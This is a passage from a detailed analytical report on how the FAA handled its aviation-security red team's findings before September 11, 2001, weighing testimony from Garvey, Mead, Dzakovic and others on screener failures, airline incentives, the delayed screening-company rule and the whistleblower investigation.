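Garvey denied that the FAA had wasted the team's work. She wrote that the team's data was very valuable to the agency's head of security for spotting trends and system-wide problems. In some cases he took the findings to airline executives and discussed how to correct poor performance. The data also helped the FAA decide where to deploy explosives detection equipment and what research to fund. According to Garvey, the findings influenced screener training and led to changes in CAPPS and in the rules for matching bags to passengers.

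At the commission's hearing in May 2003, Commissioner Timothy Roemer asked her whether institutional reasons had kept the FAA from carrying out the team's recommendations. She answered that it had carried out "nearly all of them". She said it might have rejected a few as the wrong policy, and offered to look into any it had not adopted. She also said the team's work had helped shape the planned rule on screening companies.

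Garvey did accept one of the Inspector General's criticisms, that the FAA had not been good at telling the team what it had done with the findings. She said a new deputy head of security had recognized the problem in the summer of 2001, met with the team and promised to do better.

*Statement of Cathal L. Flynn to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (Flynn, 2004) partly supports her account. Flynn wrote that the FAA had consolidated and analyzed its test results, then presented them to the airlines and, in closed sessions, to congressional committees. By 2000, he said, the agency had an "active, continuing program to identify specific weaknesses and fix them". He listed 14,000 compliance tests in fiscal year 2000, along with 12,382 inspections of airports, airline stations and checkpoints in the United States.

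These numbers, like the FAA's equipment purchases, show that the agency was busy but not how many weaknesses it fixed. Flynn pointed to 420 new X-ray machines with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray display to train screeners and keep them alert. The FAA planned to use the software to measure how well screeners performed, but according to Mead, it never set performance standards that combined the software's results with field test results.

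Garvey's claim of "nearly all" is also hard to check because she gave no list or count of the recommendations, and the team's charter did not specify what its reports had to contain. A report could find that screeners missed most hidden bombs without recommending anything. If a report recommended better training and the FAA revised the training course, the agency could fairly say it had adopted the recommendation, even if screeners went on missing bombs.

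### Mead's reply

Mead, speaking right after Garvey, agreed with her that the FAA had told the airlines about the team's results, and said he had found no cover-up. But he said that whatever the airlines did in response "did not yield permanent improvements". He said he knew this because his auditors and investigators would go back, try to get past security, and succeed. Roemer asked whether they had succeeded at the same rates as before, and Mead did not answer directly.

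A 1996 report by his office found that screeners often missed firearms and mock explosives, as had audits going back nearly a decade earlier. In November 2001 President Bush and the leaders of the Department of Transportation ordered the office to run undercover audits at airports nationwide. Even under the stricter rules that followed September 11, the office found severe lapses in the screening of passengers and their carry-on bags.

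The results from Mead's staff show that checkpoints in general were still weak after a decade of red team reports. They do not prove that every repair had failed, because the staff were not repeating particular red team tests.

The audits that began in November 2001 also found that airlines complied very well with the rules on prescreening passengers and on screening the checked bags of those whom CAPPS had selected. This finding fits Garvey's account better, since she had named CAPPS as an area where red team findings changed policy. Perhaps such changes lasted better because airline staff could comply by following a fixed procedure, while finding a hidden bomb took skill and attention. High compliance did not ensure that a bomb would be found, since staff could send every selected bag to a CTX machine and the operator could still dismiss the alarm.

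### A response and a repair

Both officials could be right, because Garvey was mostly describing what the FAA did in response to findings, while Mead was asking whether the weaknesses had been fixed. The FAA could respond to a finding by sending a letter or changing a training course, but it could confirm a fix only by running a new test at least as hard as the one that had exposed the weakness.

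| Finding | Response | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, first round | Airlines got a few months to improve | Second round by the red team | Screeners still missed every device |
| Frankfurt, second round | Screener training and talks with German officials | None reported | Unknown |
| San Juan, baggage matching | Field investigation and letter of correction | None reported | Unknown |
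| Checkpoints in the United States | Letters, some fines and changes to training | Undercover tests by the Inspector General | Screeners still missed prohibited objects |

The FAA responded in all four cases, which is consistent with what Garvey told the commission. In the two cases with a later test, the weakness was still there. Four cases are too few to estimate how often repairs failed. The FAA may have fixed some problems that nobody retested, but it could not have known which ones without retesting them.

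Even a repair that worked could wear off. At airports where screener turnover reached 400 percent a year, the average screener stayed about three months. Suppose that screeners left at a steady rate, however long they had been in the job. The share of a trained group still at work after *t* years would then be

e^(−4*t*)

About 14 percent of the trained screeners would remain after six months, and about 2 percent after a year. Real checkpoints probably kept more of them, because some screeners stayed for years while other positions turned over constantly, and most airports had lower turnover. Still, an airline could retrain all its screeners after a red team visit, pass a hard test the following week, and have mostly untrained staff again within the year. The FAA would have needed to repeat its follow-up tests every few months to notice.

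In *Statement of Michael A. Canavan to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, Canavan (2003), Flynn's successor, wanted the FAA to respond to each red team finding by drawing up an improvement plan with airports and airlines. He argued that an airline could pay a fine without making the system any better. A joint plan would have made it clearer who had to fix what, though the FAA would still have needed to test whether the plan had worked.

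After taking over aviation security, the TSA tried to avoid the old problems in its own covert testing program. Its head, Admiral James Loy, described the previous system as one of "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon" (quoted in U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2003). This was an exaggeration, given the training in Frankfurt and the letter after San Juan.

Under the new program, testers gave immediate feedback to screeners and their supervisors. The TSA also set up a system to track recommendations. It planned to follow up when officials did not respond in time and to create a database for comparing each airport's results over time. Dzakovic criticized much of this program, including how realistic its tests were. He conceded that the TSA was "doing well" at sharing its results, but he doubted that it had adequate means to make sure anyone corrected the problems.

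## Why airlines were not made to repair the weaknesses

When an airline learned of a failed red team test, fixing the problem usually meant spending money, mostly on better screeners, and the airline had little financial reason to do so. Mead told the 9/11 Commission that security was a "cost center" for the airlines, which were under strong pressure to limit both its cost and its effect on their operations. Passengers noticed a long line or a late departure, but they could not tell whether a checkpoint would catch a hidden bomb.

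Airlines stood to lose a great deal from an attack. James May, president of the Air Transport Association, the trade group for the major airlines, testified in May 2003 that traffic was still below its pre-September 11 level. But an airline could not buy much protection on its own. Several airlines often shared a checkpoint, and anyone who had cleared one could move freely around that secured part of the airport. An airline that paid for good screening shared the benefit with its competitors and was still exposed to their weaker checkpoints. Screening companies had the same problem on a smaller scale. GAO found computer-based training systems partly idle because the FAA had installed them in one company's area and other companies would not send their staff to a competitor.

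### Pay and turnover

In its June 2000 report, GAO named rapid turnover as the main cause of screeners' poor performance, and the FAA and the industry attributed the turnover largely to low pay. Some companies at many of the largest airports started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and at some airports the starting wage was the federal minimum of $5.15. At one airport the auditors visited, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7.

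Screener turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 percent in the year to April 1999, ranging from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St. Louis. Five airports reported 200 percent or more. The median was 110 percent, which means a typical large airport replaced the equivalent of its whole screening staff a little more than once a year. A few airports with very high turnover raised the average. All 19 followed the same federal rules, so something else must explain the differences, perhaps local wages and job markets.

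One airport trained 993 screeners over about a year, and 142 of them remained at the end. An earlier study that GAO cited found that about 90 percent of the screeners at any given checkpoint had less than six months' experience. The FAA and the airlines had known about these problems since at least 1979, when their joint task force concluded that screeners missed test objects because of turnover, low pay and inadequate training. Turnover had since become worse.

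Low bids also gave contractors a reason to skimp on hiring. In October 2000, according to Mead, one of the country's largest security companies pleaded guilty to falsifying criminal history checks and screener qualification records at a major airport. It paid more than $1 million in fines and restitution.

### How five other countries did it

GAO visited five countries in Europe and North America to see whether other arrangements worked better. In most of them, the government or the airport was responsible for screening. Security companies often did the work, but they did not report to the airlines. Most of the five countries required more training than the FAA's 12 hours in the classroom and 40 hours on the job, and most paid screeners more. Belgian screeners earned the equivalent of about $14 an hour. The highest turnover rate among the five was about 50 percent a year, and one country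 reported less than 5 percent.

GAO's comparison cannot show that moving responsibility away from the airlines would have fixed American screening. The five countries differed from the United States in several other ways. They let only ticketed passengers through the checkpoint, for example, and some had screeners pat passengers down at random. GAO had also picked them from a list of countries that FAA and industry officials considered good at screening, so it had no examples of airports or governments doing the job badly. Its only performance results came from the FAA's joint test with one of the countries.

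FAA officials added that Americans might not accept some foreign practices, and that the five countries had far fewer airports and screeners. GAO could not tell which differences mattered and recommended no change to American screening practices. The evidence on turnover is stronger than the evidence on detection, because all five countries kept their screeners longer.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

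The FAA's main way of pressuring an airline was a fine of up to $11,000 for each standard test object that screeners missed. Mead told the 9/11 Commission that the fines were "a cost of doing business" and asked what else the FAA could have done to the airlines: "Fire them?" Garvey agreed.

A rough calculation supports them. GAO put the number of screeners at about 18,000. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, a raise of one dollar an hour would have cost airlines about $36 million a year, ignoring payroll taxes and any savings from lower turnover. Flynn counted 14,000 compliance tests in fiscal year 2000. Suppose that screeners missed 20 percent of the objects, as they had in 1987, and that the FAA imposed the maximum fine every time. The fines would have come to

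14,000 × 0.20 × $11,000 ≈ $31 million

Even this is less than the cost of the raise, which would have prevented only some of the misses. In practice, the FAA often sent a letter of correction with no penalty. An airline that considered only the fines would have saved money by continuing to pay them instead of giving the raise.

The raise would not have been ruinous. May estimated that the industry had spent $300 million to $500 million a year on security before September 11, so $36 million would have added about 7 to 12 percent. (The trade association had also given a figure of $1 billion, which May traced to an airline executive's offhand comment.)

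### The rule to certify screening companies

Garvey said the FAA wanted a rule to certify screening companies because fines were weak. The rule would let the FAA take away a company's certificate if its screeners performed badly, which would hurt a low bidder much more than a fine on the airline that had hired it.

GAO had recommended performance standards for screening in 1987. On October 9, 1996, less than three months after the crash of TWA flight 800, a new law directed the FAA to certify screening companies and set uniform standards. The FAA asked for public comment in March 1997 and received 20 responses. Most agreed that the country needed national standards, though about a third thought that certifying individual screeners would do more good.

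In May 1998 the FAA withdrew the notice, explaining in *Certification of Screening Companies* (1998) that it first needed a reliable way to measure how well screeners performed. It planned to use the Threat Image Projection software, which it expected to take another six to eight months to validate. The concern was reasonable, because a performance standard is of little use without a consistent way to measure performance. But the FAA already ran thousands of compliance tests a year, and it could have explored using their results in the standards in 1998. By 2000 it was considering this option, because the software would not reach every airport until 2003.

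The FAA validated the software in January 1999, after what GAO called "several delays", and published its proposal a year later. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2002), the proposal would have made screening companies directly accountable to the FAA, raised the qualifications for screeners and their managers, and required the new software on all X-ray machines. Airlines would still have overseen the screening companies they hired.

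Two airline associations asked for 90 more days to comment on the FAA's proposal to certify screening companies, which they said was long and complex. The FAA gave them 30 because Congress had told it to improve screener training without delay (FAA, *Certification of Screening Companies*, 2000). The agency then aimed to issue the final rule by May 2001, more than two years after its original target. "Five years is too long to wait," complained a senator who had proposed some of the 1996 requirements, at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000.

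The FAA was ready to issue its screening rule in the week of September 10, 2001. Route Fifty (2001) reported that the rule would require 40 hours of classroom training, followed by an FAA test for each screener. After the attacks, the Department of Transportation held the rule back so that advisory teams could reconsider the requirements. Congress soon handed screening to the federal government, and the TSA dropped the rule as obsolete.

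Issuing the rule by the May 2001 target would have made little difference by September, because the FAA did not expect to certify the first companies until 2002. The earlier delays mattered more, because if the FAA had issued the rule in March 1999, as it first planned, certified companies might have been running checkpoints by 2001.

### The cost-benefit test

Garvey told the 9/11 Commission that the rule was "extraordinarily expensive" and that the FAA had pulled it back a couple of times because it "wasn't meeting the cost-benefit analysis". The 1998 notice does not give this reason for the delay, but she may have been thinking mainly of later drafts. She also said the rule was ready in the fall of 2000, almost a year before its planned release. Mead explained that a proposed rule had to pass through the office of the Secretary of Transportation and then the Office of Management and Budget,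 which reviews regulations for the White House. Officials there would "raise eyebrows" if the costs exceeded the benefits, and better screeners would certainly cost more.

In its simplest form, a security rule passes such a test if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly probability of a successful attack, *L* is the loss from that attack, and *C* is the yearly cost of the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $100 million a year. If the attack would cause a loss of $1 billion, roughly that of an airliner destroyed with everyone aboard, the rule must lower the yearly probability by

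$100 million ÷ $1 billion = 10 percentage points

If the loss would be $50 billion, because the attack also kills thousands of people on the ground, the rule needs to lower the probability by only

$100 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.2 percentage points

Even if the rule made screening perfect, it could remove only the risk that already existed, so with the smaller loss it would fail unless the chance of a successful attack was at least 10 percent a year. Past attacks gave little indication of whether the chance was that high. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, reports that nobody had bombed or hijacked an American airliner in over a decade. If the risk was the same every year, ten years without an attack are compatible with any yearly probability up to about 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10), at 95 percent confidence).

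The red team's findings also affect this calculation, because they change the estimate of how much a rule could improve detection. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone tries to carry a bomb through a checkpoint. An analyst who trusts the field offices might assume that the rule raises the detection rate from 90 to 95 percent, while one who trusts the red team might assume an increase from 10 to 50 percent.

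| Assumed detection rate | Fall in yearly probability | Yearly benefit if the loss is $1 billion | Yearly benefit if the loss is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field offices: 90% to 95% | 0.25 points | $2.5 million | $125 million |
| Red team: 10% to 50% | 2 points | $20 million | $1 billion |

Using the red team's figures makes the benefit eight times as large. But whichever detection rates the analyst uses, the $100 million rule fails the cost-benefit test with the smaller loss and passes with the larger one. So in this example, even if everyone at the FAA had believed the red team, the rule could have failed because analysts assumed the wrong attack. The table leaves out deterrence, which would add to the benefit if better screening discouraged some attackers.

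Before 2001, officials mostly thought about the smaller kind of loss. The commission's staff noted that bombs on aircraft had killed many people and hijackings had not, so officials worried most about explosives. They would have given a rule little credit for making screeners better at finding a hijacker's weapons.

Mead accepted cost-benefit analysis as one tool among many but thought it could play too big a role in security, because nobody can say how many lives a better screener will save from a speculative attack. Thomas Kean, the commission's chairman, suggested that a proper analysis would have favored the rule immediately, given the lives it might have saved, but that is easier to say in hindsight. Regulators still need some way to turn down expensive measures that achieve little, and the FAA could not have just assumed the worst attack anyone could describe. But it could have shown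 how the result changed with the size of the attack and let senior officials decide which risk to accept. $100 million is about 14 cents for each of the roughly 700 million passengers a year that Garvey mentioned.

### Lobbying and pressure over delays

Critics had a simpler explanation, that the FAA gave in to the airlines. Elson told Salon, in *The last line of defense*, that the agency was "chary of doing anything that would cost the airlines money". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wanted Congress to take security away from the FAA, made the most detailed case in *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* (2001). It calculated that the nine largest airlines and their trade association spent $62.9 million on lobbying from 1997 to 2000, and that the industry gave $10.9 million to federal election campaigns. In 2000 the industry employed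 210 lobbyists, 108 of whom had worked for the federal government.

These totals cover all the airlines' lobbying, including on matters unrelated to security, so they show that the industry had access but not how it used that access. The evidence that airlines fought the certification rule is fairly weak. According to May, his association had recommended in 1996 that screening contractors be certified. GAO found that most of the airline representatives it contacted thought certification could improve screening. The associations won extra time for comments, but only 30 days in a process that took nearly five years. They may have pressed harder in private over the cost. Public Citizen's better criticism is that the rule would still have let airlines hire the lowest bidder, whatever its record, although enforced standards would have limited how bad that bidder could be.

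The airlines' resistance is much clearer on matching bags to passengers. For years they said that matching on domestic flights would cost too much and bring the system to a standstill. Public Citizen cited an FAA-funded study with a projected average delay of seven minutes on 14 percent of flights and a projected cost of 25 to 52 cents per passenger. After September 11, airlines could choose between bag matching and other measures until enough scanners were available. They chose bag matching, and Mead noted that the system did not come to a halt. Matching was probably easier by then because far fewer people were flying, but the airlines' prediction still looks badly exaggerated.

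Senator John McCain told the 9/11 Commission that industry complaints had repeatedly obstructed what Congress set out to do, and that Congress shared the blame. He said that GAO had identified industry resistance and a lack of funding as significant obstacles to better security. When a commissioner asked May about reports of heavy lobbying in the 1990s to weaken security rules, May said he had no personal knowledge of it but would not be surprised if the association had worked for rules that were "as cost effective as they could be".

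Congress was also pushing the FAA to deal with delays. Demand for flights was starting to exceed what the system could handle, and constituents were complaining. The 9/11 Commission staff found that Congress concentrated on these problems, including through a proposed "passenger bill of rights", while the FAA's leaders focused on safety, capacity, customer service and economic issues. The public was not asking for tighter security either. In a poll from the end of the 1990s, 78 percent of respondents called poor maintenance a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism. Congress had ordered the certification rule, and some members complained that it was late, but slower checkpoints would have drawn complaints sooner.

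### The industry's defense

May argued that the airlines had run a security system that the FAA had designed, directed and approved, and that it was built mainly to stop conventional hijackings. He knew of no departure from the screening rules that had contributed to the attacks. From 1990 until September 11, he said, the system had checked some nine billion passengers on 50 million flights without incident. He conceded that it had been less effective than anyone would have liked, but concluded that overall "it did do what it was intended to do."

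He had a good point about responsibility. Companies generally do little more than regulators require when extra effort costs money, and the FAA knew how the airlines were hiring screeners. If the minimum was too low, it was the government's job to raise it. The argument is less convincing when the industry applies it to measures it had opposed, such as domestic bag matching.

The nine billion passengers are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost none of them were trying to hijack or bomb an airliner. If nobody had tried, a checkpoint that caught nothing would have had the same record. The thousands of guns that screeners found each year suggest that the checkpoints stopped or deterred some people. But the system was supposed to catch guns and bombs, and screeners repeatedly missed them in tests. Mead wrote that the system had significant weaknesses "even for the type of threat the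 model was designed to prevent".

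## The whistleblowers' complaints and what investigators concluded

After about two years on the red team, Dzakovic decided that reporting weaknesses to his superiors would not get them fixed. In the late 1990s he complained to Garvey and the Secretary of Transportation, as well as to the Inspector General, the GAO and members of Congress. A month after the attacks he went to the Office of Special Counsel, and this time the government investigated. The investigators agreed that the FAA had handled the team's work badly, but found no evidence that officials had set out to hide it.

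### Complaints before the attacks

Most of the evidence about the early complaints comes from Dzakovic, and he was not consistent about their order. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) described a 1998 letter to Garvey as part of his attempt to use normal channels before he went outside the FAA. In his spoken testimony to the 9/11 Commission on the same day, he said he sent the letter after visiting the Inspector General and the GAO. He dated the letter to August 1998 but did not date the visits.

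Dzakovic and Elson went to the Inspector General's office together. According to Dzakovic, a senior official there said the office now took a gentler approach to the FAA because a former Inspector General, Mary Schiavo, had been aggressive toward the agency and this had caused political trouble. Dzakovic said the official later told him that he could do nothing against the FAA without "a dead body and a smoking gun". The commission did not hear the office's side of this. Mead had testified earlier that day, but nobody asked him about it.

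The Inspector General could investigate the FAA and publish his findings, but he could not order it to change anything. Even so, the official seems to have understated the office's power. In December 1998 the office began its own covert tests of access to secure areas, and the published results put pressure on the FAA. However, those tests dealt with doors and badges, while Dzakovic and Elson had asked for help with the FAA's treatment of the red team.

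Dzakovic said the GAO staff were extremely concerned but explained that they had no authority to act and took their orders from Congress. Bob Monetti, whose son died on Pan Am flight 103, joined some of these meetings. The GAO could audit the FAA and make recommendations. Dzakovic learned only later that it had been reporting on weak airport security for about 20 years.

The group then gave the same documents to senators and representatives on the subcommittees that oversaw the FAA. These legislators could have held hearings or changed the agency's budget and legal duties. Dzakovic said they did nothing, but he did not name them, so his claim is hard to check.

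In the August 1998 letter, Dzakovic told Garvey that aviation security had a culture of gross mismanagement. He said she never replied. He had sent a copy to Rodney Slater, the Secretary of Transportation, who did reply and advised Garvey to look into some of the issues. Slater had more direct power over the FAA than anyone else Dzakovic approached, since the agency was part of his department. According to Dzakovic, Slater's advice led to nothing. The commissioners did not ask Garvey about the letter at the hearing.

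### Warnings about Logan

On May 18, 1999, an FAA security agent wrote to the Inspector General's office that Boston's Logan airport was "in a critical state of non-compliance" with federal security rules. Two of the four planes hijacked on September 11 took off from Logan. Dzakovic, who quoted the letter to the commission, said that the agent had grown frustrated with the FAA's internal channels and that the Inspector General's office took no credible action.

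The letter shows that an FAA insider had warned the office about Logan more than two years before the attacks, but the subject of the warning is less clear. The sentence Dzakovic quoted begins "as a result of this situation", and he did not explain the situation. It could have been screeners missing weapons, or something less relevant to the hijackings, such as poor control of employee badges.

Dzakovic had the letter from Brian Sullivan, a retired FAA special agent who gave his own warnings in 2001. Sullivan worked with a local television crew to expose security gaps at Logan. The September 11 Digital Archive's *Boston Federal Aviation Administration Filings* include a transcript of the May 6, 2001, broadcast, which described how the station's investigators had got dangerous objects past security. Boston 25 News (2021), as the station is now called, also recalled revealing the lapses months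 before the attacks.

Sullivan also wrote to Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts. The September 11 Digital Archive's *Security Warnings Went Unheeded* dates this letter to August 2001, but PR Newswire's *TSA Misusing SSI to Avoid Embarrassment, Liability, Former FAA Special Agent Charges* says Sullivan warned in May of multiple hijackings from Logan, which fits better with the date of the broadcast.

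FAA's *Physical Security Assessment* (2001), dated November 6, argued that Logan had been as secure as any other airport in the country. This may well be true, but it is a weak defense given what the red team had found at other airports. A month later, the Special Advisory Task Force on Massport (2001), which reported to the governor of Massachusetts, listed lapses at Logan that had drawn significant media attention before the attacks, so anyone who followed the local news could have known by then that security there was weak.

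### The Special Counsel's procedure

Federal employees can use the Office of Special Counsel as a secure channel to report violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the office finds a "substantial likelihood" that one of these has occurred, it requires the agency concerned to investigate. The agency must report its findings and any corrective or disciplinary action, according to the office's announcement of the outcome of Dzakovic's case. The office then checks whether the report is complete and its findings appear reasonable, and sends it to the president and Congress.

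The office therefore relied on the accused agency's own department for the facts. It could ask questions and criticize the answers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About October 2001 | Dzakovic files his disclosure |
| February 5, 2002 | Special Counsel Elaine Kaplan refers it to Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, who passes the investigation to Mead |
| August 16, 2002 | Mead sends Kaplan his report |
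| November 5 and December 4, 2002 | Kaplan receives comments from Dzakovic and then from his attorney |
| January 30, 2003 | Kaplan asks Mineta about corrective action, accountability and Dzakovic's job |
| February 24, 2003 | Admiral Loy answers for Mineta |
| March 6, 2003 | Mead's staff interview Dzakovic again at Kaplan's request |
| March 18, 2003 | Kaplan writes to the president |

Dzakovic's main charge was that FAA security managers had deliberately suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. He supported it with several more specific accusations, mostly against Flynn and Boivin. Both had retired by the time Mead's investigators interviewed them, and both adamantly denied suppressing anything.

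### Return visits and the range of tests

Dzakovic said Flynn and Boivin had told agents not to return to airports that had especially poor results. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found no evidence of this. After the failed test in San Juan in 1998, the team returned there in 1999, 2000 and 2001. It also tested London's Heathrow in 1996 and returned in 1999 and 2001.

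The return visits are good evidence that the team was not banned from going back to San Juan. But most of them may have involved different kinds of tests, as Dzakovic claimed, so the team could still have been ordered not to repeat a particular test that had gone badly.

The investigators said that follow-up was never the team's job. They relied partly on the two accused men and on Boivin's own charter for this explanation. But Boivin wrote the charter in 1994, before any of the disputed events, so he did not invent this division of work as an excuse.

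Dzakovic also said that whenever the team found a major problem, the FAA restricted that type of testing, until agents were doing little in the United States except CTX tests. He told Kaplan's office that a binder of the team's statistics would show the pattern. Mead's staff analyzed the binder and reported that the team had continued all four of its main types of testing to the end, despite high failure rates. They said the large checkpoint study of 1997 and 1998 was a special project. The team never repeated it nationwide but kept testing checkpoints as part of its regular work.

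This contradicts Dzakovic's testimony that the FAA prohibited the team from testing checkpoints after 1998. But Kaplan's letter, which summarizes the analysis, does not give the number of tests per year, so the team could have kept running every type of test while testing checkpoints much less often. The list of special projects fits Dzakovic's account a little better. It shows several between 1992 and January 1999, covering access control, new screening systems and checkpoints, but only one afterward, an evaluation of bomb-sniffing dogs in 2000. The FAA may have had fewer questions for the team by then. Mead's staff agreed with Dzakovic that the team should have done more aggressive testing.

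### Advance notice of CTX tests

In August 1999 Boivin told agents by e-mail to contact the FAA's local security manager before testing CTX machines. The investigators confirmed this and agreed that it broke the charter's rule that tests be unannounced. They argued that Boivin, who had written the charter and managed the team, was entitled to change the charter, although doing so by e-mail was poor practice.

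Boivin said he wanted to save money, because agents kept arriving to find a machine out of service or nobody trained to run it. He said agents were to ask whether a machine and an operator were available, without giving the exact date or time of the test. Several team members supported his account. Mead's staff, who had often found broken machines during their own tests, considered the explanation plausible. They also noted that the local managers worked for the FAA and were not responsible for the airlines' performance, so a warning would have helped the screeners only if it had been passed on to them.

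Dzakovic did not remember broken machines being a problem, and said that when one was down, agents could have tested the airline's manual backup. The investigators answered that CTX machines had no backup systems at the time, and that these trips were meant to collect results from working machines. Dzakovic said agents had occasionally tested backups and recorded the results as "non-tests". The investigators conceded that a better-managed team could have planned for broken machines.

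Their main evidence that the notice did no harm was that the team's failure rate rose slightly afterward. Dzakovic had two good objections to this. He said that the team was switching to test objects that were harder to recognize, and that most agents ignored the instruction. (He also said that Ed Kittel, the team's acting manager, soon abolished it.)

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that CTX machines and their operators detect 30 percent of test objects before the change. The new objects then lower the detection rate to 20 percent on unannounced trips, while advance notice doubles it to 40 percent. If agents give notice on a quarter of trips, the overall rate is

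0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

The failure rate rose from 70 to 75 percent even though advance notice doubled the detection rate. Investigators would have learned more by comparing announced and unannounced trips from the same months.

Dzakovic's two trips with perfect detection were no better as evidence, because investigators found that he had also been on missions with perfect results before the policy, and that another mission right after it took effect included a failure. He said he knew of a witness who could confirm that the notices also covered other kinds of tests. The witness agreed to an anonymous telephone interview but then declined, citing fear of retaliation.

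Advance notice made the tests less realistic, whatever Boivin's motive was. If broken machines were the problem, headquarters could have collected regular status reports on every machine instead of having red team agents call an airport shortly before a test.

### The order at San Juan

Dzakovic's account of what Boivin told him in San Juan changed over time. According to Mead, Dzakovic first alleged that Boivin had told him not to write a report on the trip and not to return. In his interview with the investigators, Dzakovic said that he had written a report but that Boivin had ordered him to leave out a remark. He said an airline manager had told his colleague Carrie Hancasky, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security." In his 2003 testimony, he again said that Boivin had ordered him not to write a report.

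The investigators found the report, which did not include the remark. That fits Dzakovic's second version, but it would also fit if nobody had made the remark. Hancasky did not recall the remark. Boivin did not remember the trip but denied that he would have told anyone to leave out such a comment. He said he would have sent it to the local field office for investigation.

Hancasky's answer probably weakens Dzakovic's case more than Boivin's denial does. She had no obvious reason to protect Boivin, and she later contributed to Dzakovic's rebuttal. She could easily have forgotten a remark from four years earlier. But without her support, the charge depends on Dzakovic's memory, and his accounts differ on whether he wrote a report.

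### The threat-image study

The last accusation concerned Threat Image Projection, the screener-training software. In November 1998 and January 1999, Dzakovic helped with a study in Reno, Nevada, led by Tony Fainberg, who ran the policy and planning office in the FAA's security division. They took the five screeners with the best scores on the software's images and the five with the worst, and tested how well each group found real objects. If the software measured skill accurately, the high scorers should have done better.

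Dzakovic said that one of the screeners who scored worst on the software was exceptionally good at finding real objects, and that Fainberg told him to exclude her. Fainberg denied excluding anyone. He said he had no motive to, because one unusual screener would not have appreciably affected the conclusion.

This argument is weak for a study of ten people. Suppose the top five screeners find 70 percent of real objects, four of the bottom five find 40 percent, and the exceptional screener finds 90 percent. The average for the bottom group is then

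(4 × 40% + 90%) ÷ 5 = 50%

The groups differ by 20 points. Without her, the bottom group averages 40 percent and the gap grows to 30 points, which makes the software look considerably better.

Fainberg's possible motive does not prove that he excluded screeners. David Hobbs, who led the red team's part of the study, said that as far as he knew, nobody had excluded any. Kaplan wrote that conflicting testimony had kept the investigators from substantiating the charge. Counting the screeners in Fainberg's final results might have settled the question, but Mead's report does not give that number.

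The investigators did find a different flaw in the study. Fainberg had used software scores that the screening company collected well before the tests with real objects. Eric Neiderman, a research psychologist at the FAA, told them that the study was only a basic assessment and that the agency had run a proper validation study in 2000. But the GAO dated the software's validation to January 1999, the month of the second Reno tests, so the FAA may have relied on early evidence more than Neiderman suggested.

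### Mismanaged, but not suppressed

Kaplan concluded that Mead's investigation had substantiated the allegations that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and that this had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The investigation had not substantiated the allegation that managers deliberately covered up or suppressed the team's findings.

News reports have sometimes confused Kaplan's conclusions with the Inspector General's. AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, for instance, says the Inspector General's report concluded that the program was "grossly mismanaged", but those were Kaplan's words. Mead had written more mildly of "programmatic weaknesses", which Kaplan judged to amount to one of the kinds of wrongdoing her office handles. Her letter is also inconsistent about Dzakovic's main allegation. She wrote that the investigation supported the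 "crux" of his disclosure, which was mismanagement, but elsewhere she described the crux as deliberate suppression, which the investigation did not substantiate.

Dzakovic thought the outcome was absurd and compared it to a murder investigation that confirms the victim was murdered but finds no evidence that anyone did it. The comparison doesn't really work, because murder requires intent, while officials can waste years of warnings through mismanagement without anyone deciding to suppress them.

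The evidence fits mismanagement better than concealment. Headquarters passed summaries of the team's reports to the field offices, told the German authorities about the Frankfurt failures and used them to ask Congress for money. Its operations staff also requested the checkpoint study. Officials who wanted to hide the team's results would probably not have done these things. The FAA also failed to tell the team about the training it had arranged in Frankfurt, but this seems careless, since telling them would have made its managers look better.

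Selective suppression is harder to rule out. Managers could have publicized results that helped them get new equipment and ignored those that would have led to a fight with the airlines. Dzakovic's evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits ordinary neglect, and the investigators reported no document or witness showing that managers suppressed results deliberately.

The two sides also used the term "cover-up" differently. When Roemer pressed Dzakovic on it at the 9/11 Commission hearing, Dzakovic said that someone else would have to define it, but that in his opinion the FAA had covered up the results and "did nothing with it". When another commissioner, John Lehman, asked him for the cause, much of Dzakovic's answer described mismanagement. He named pressure from the airlines and incompetent managers, and added that people do not advance in government by constantly digging up dirt.

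Kaplan wrote that the result was the same either way, because aviation security was seriously compromised. The danger to passengers was the same, but the remedies are different. Tracking and better procedures can help an agency that loses warnings through neglect, but they help much less if its managers want the warnings lost. Dzakovic therefore wanted a red team completely independent of the TSA.

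### Whether the Inspector General was the right judge

Dzakovic also objected that Mead's office had turned him and Elson away before the attacks and had received the Logan letter in 1999. If the office now found that FAA managers had deliberately hidden the team's results, people would ask why it had not acted when it first heard the charge. He accused the office of falsifying its report by leaving out his documents and his witnesses' critical statements, and said it had never interviewed many of those witnesses. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group whose lawyers represented him, collected more than 500 pages of statements and documents from other current and former employees.

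Neither Mead's report nor Kaplan's letter addresses the conflict of interest, which may have affected how thoroughly the investigators looked. They did not examine most of the return trips and accepted Boivin's explanation for the advance notice without much further inquiry, choices that both favored the innocent explanation.

But the office had little record of protecting the FAA. It had publicly criticized the agency's security for years, and its report on the red team was damaging. Kaplan also questioned the investigators on most of Dzakovic's specific objections. They told her they had interviewed him twice and considered all relevant documents, and a third interview produced nothing that changed their conclusions. Dzakovic later told the commission that Kaplan had "flunked" a first draft as inadequate. According to her letter, she had asked for clarifications and then found the investigation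 reasonable.

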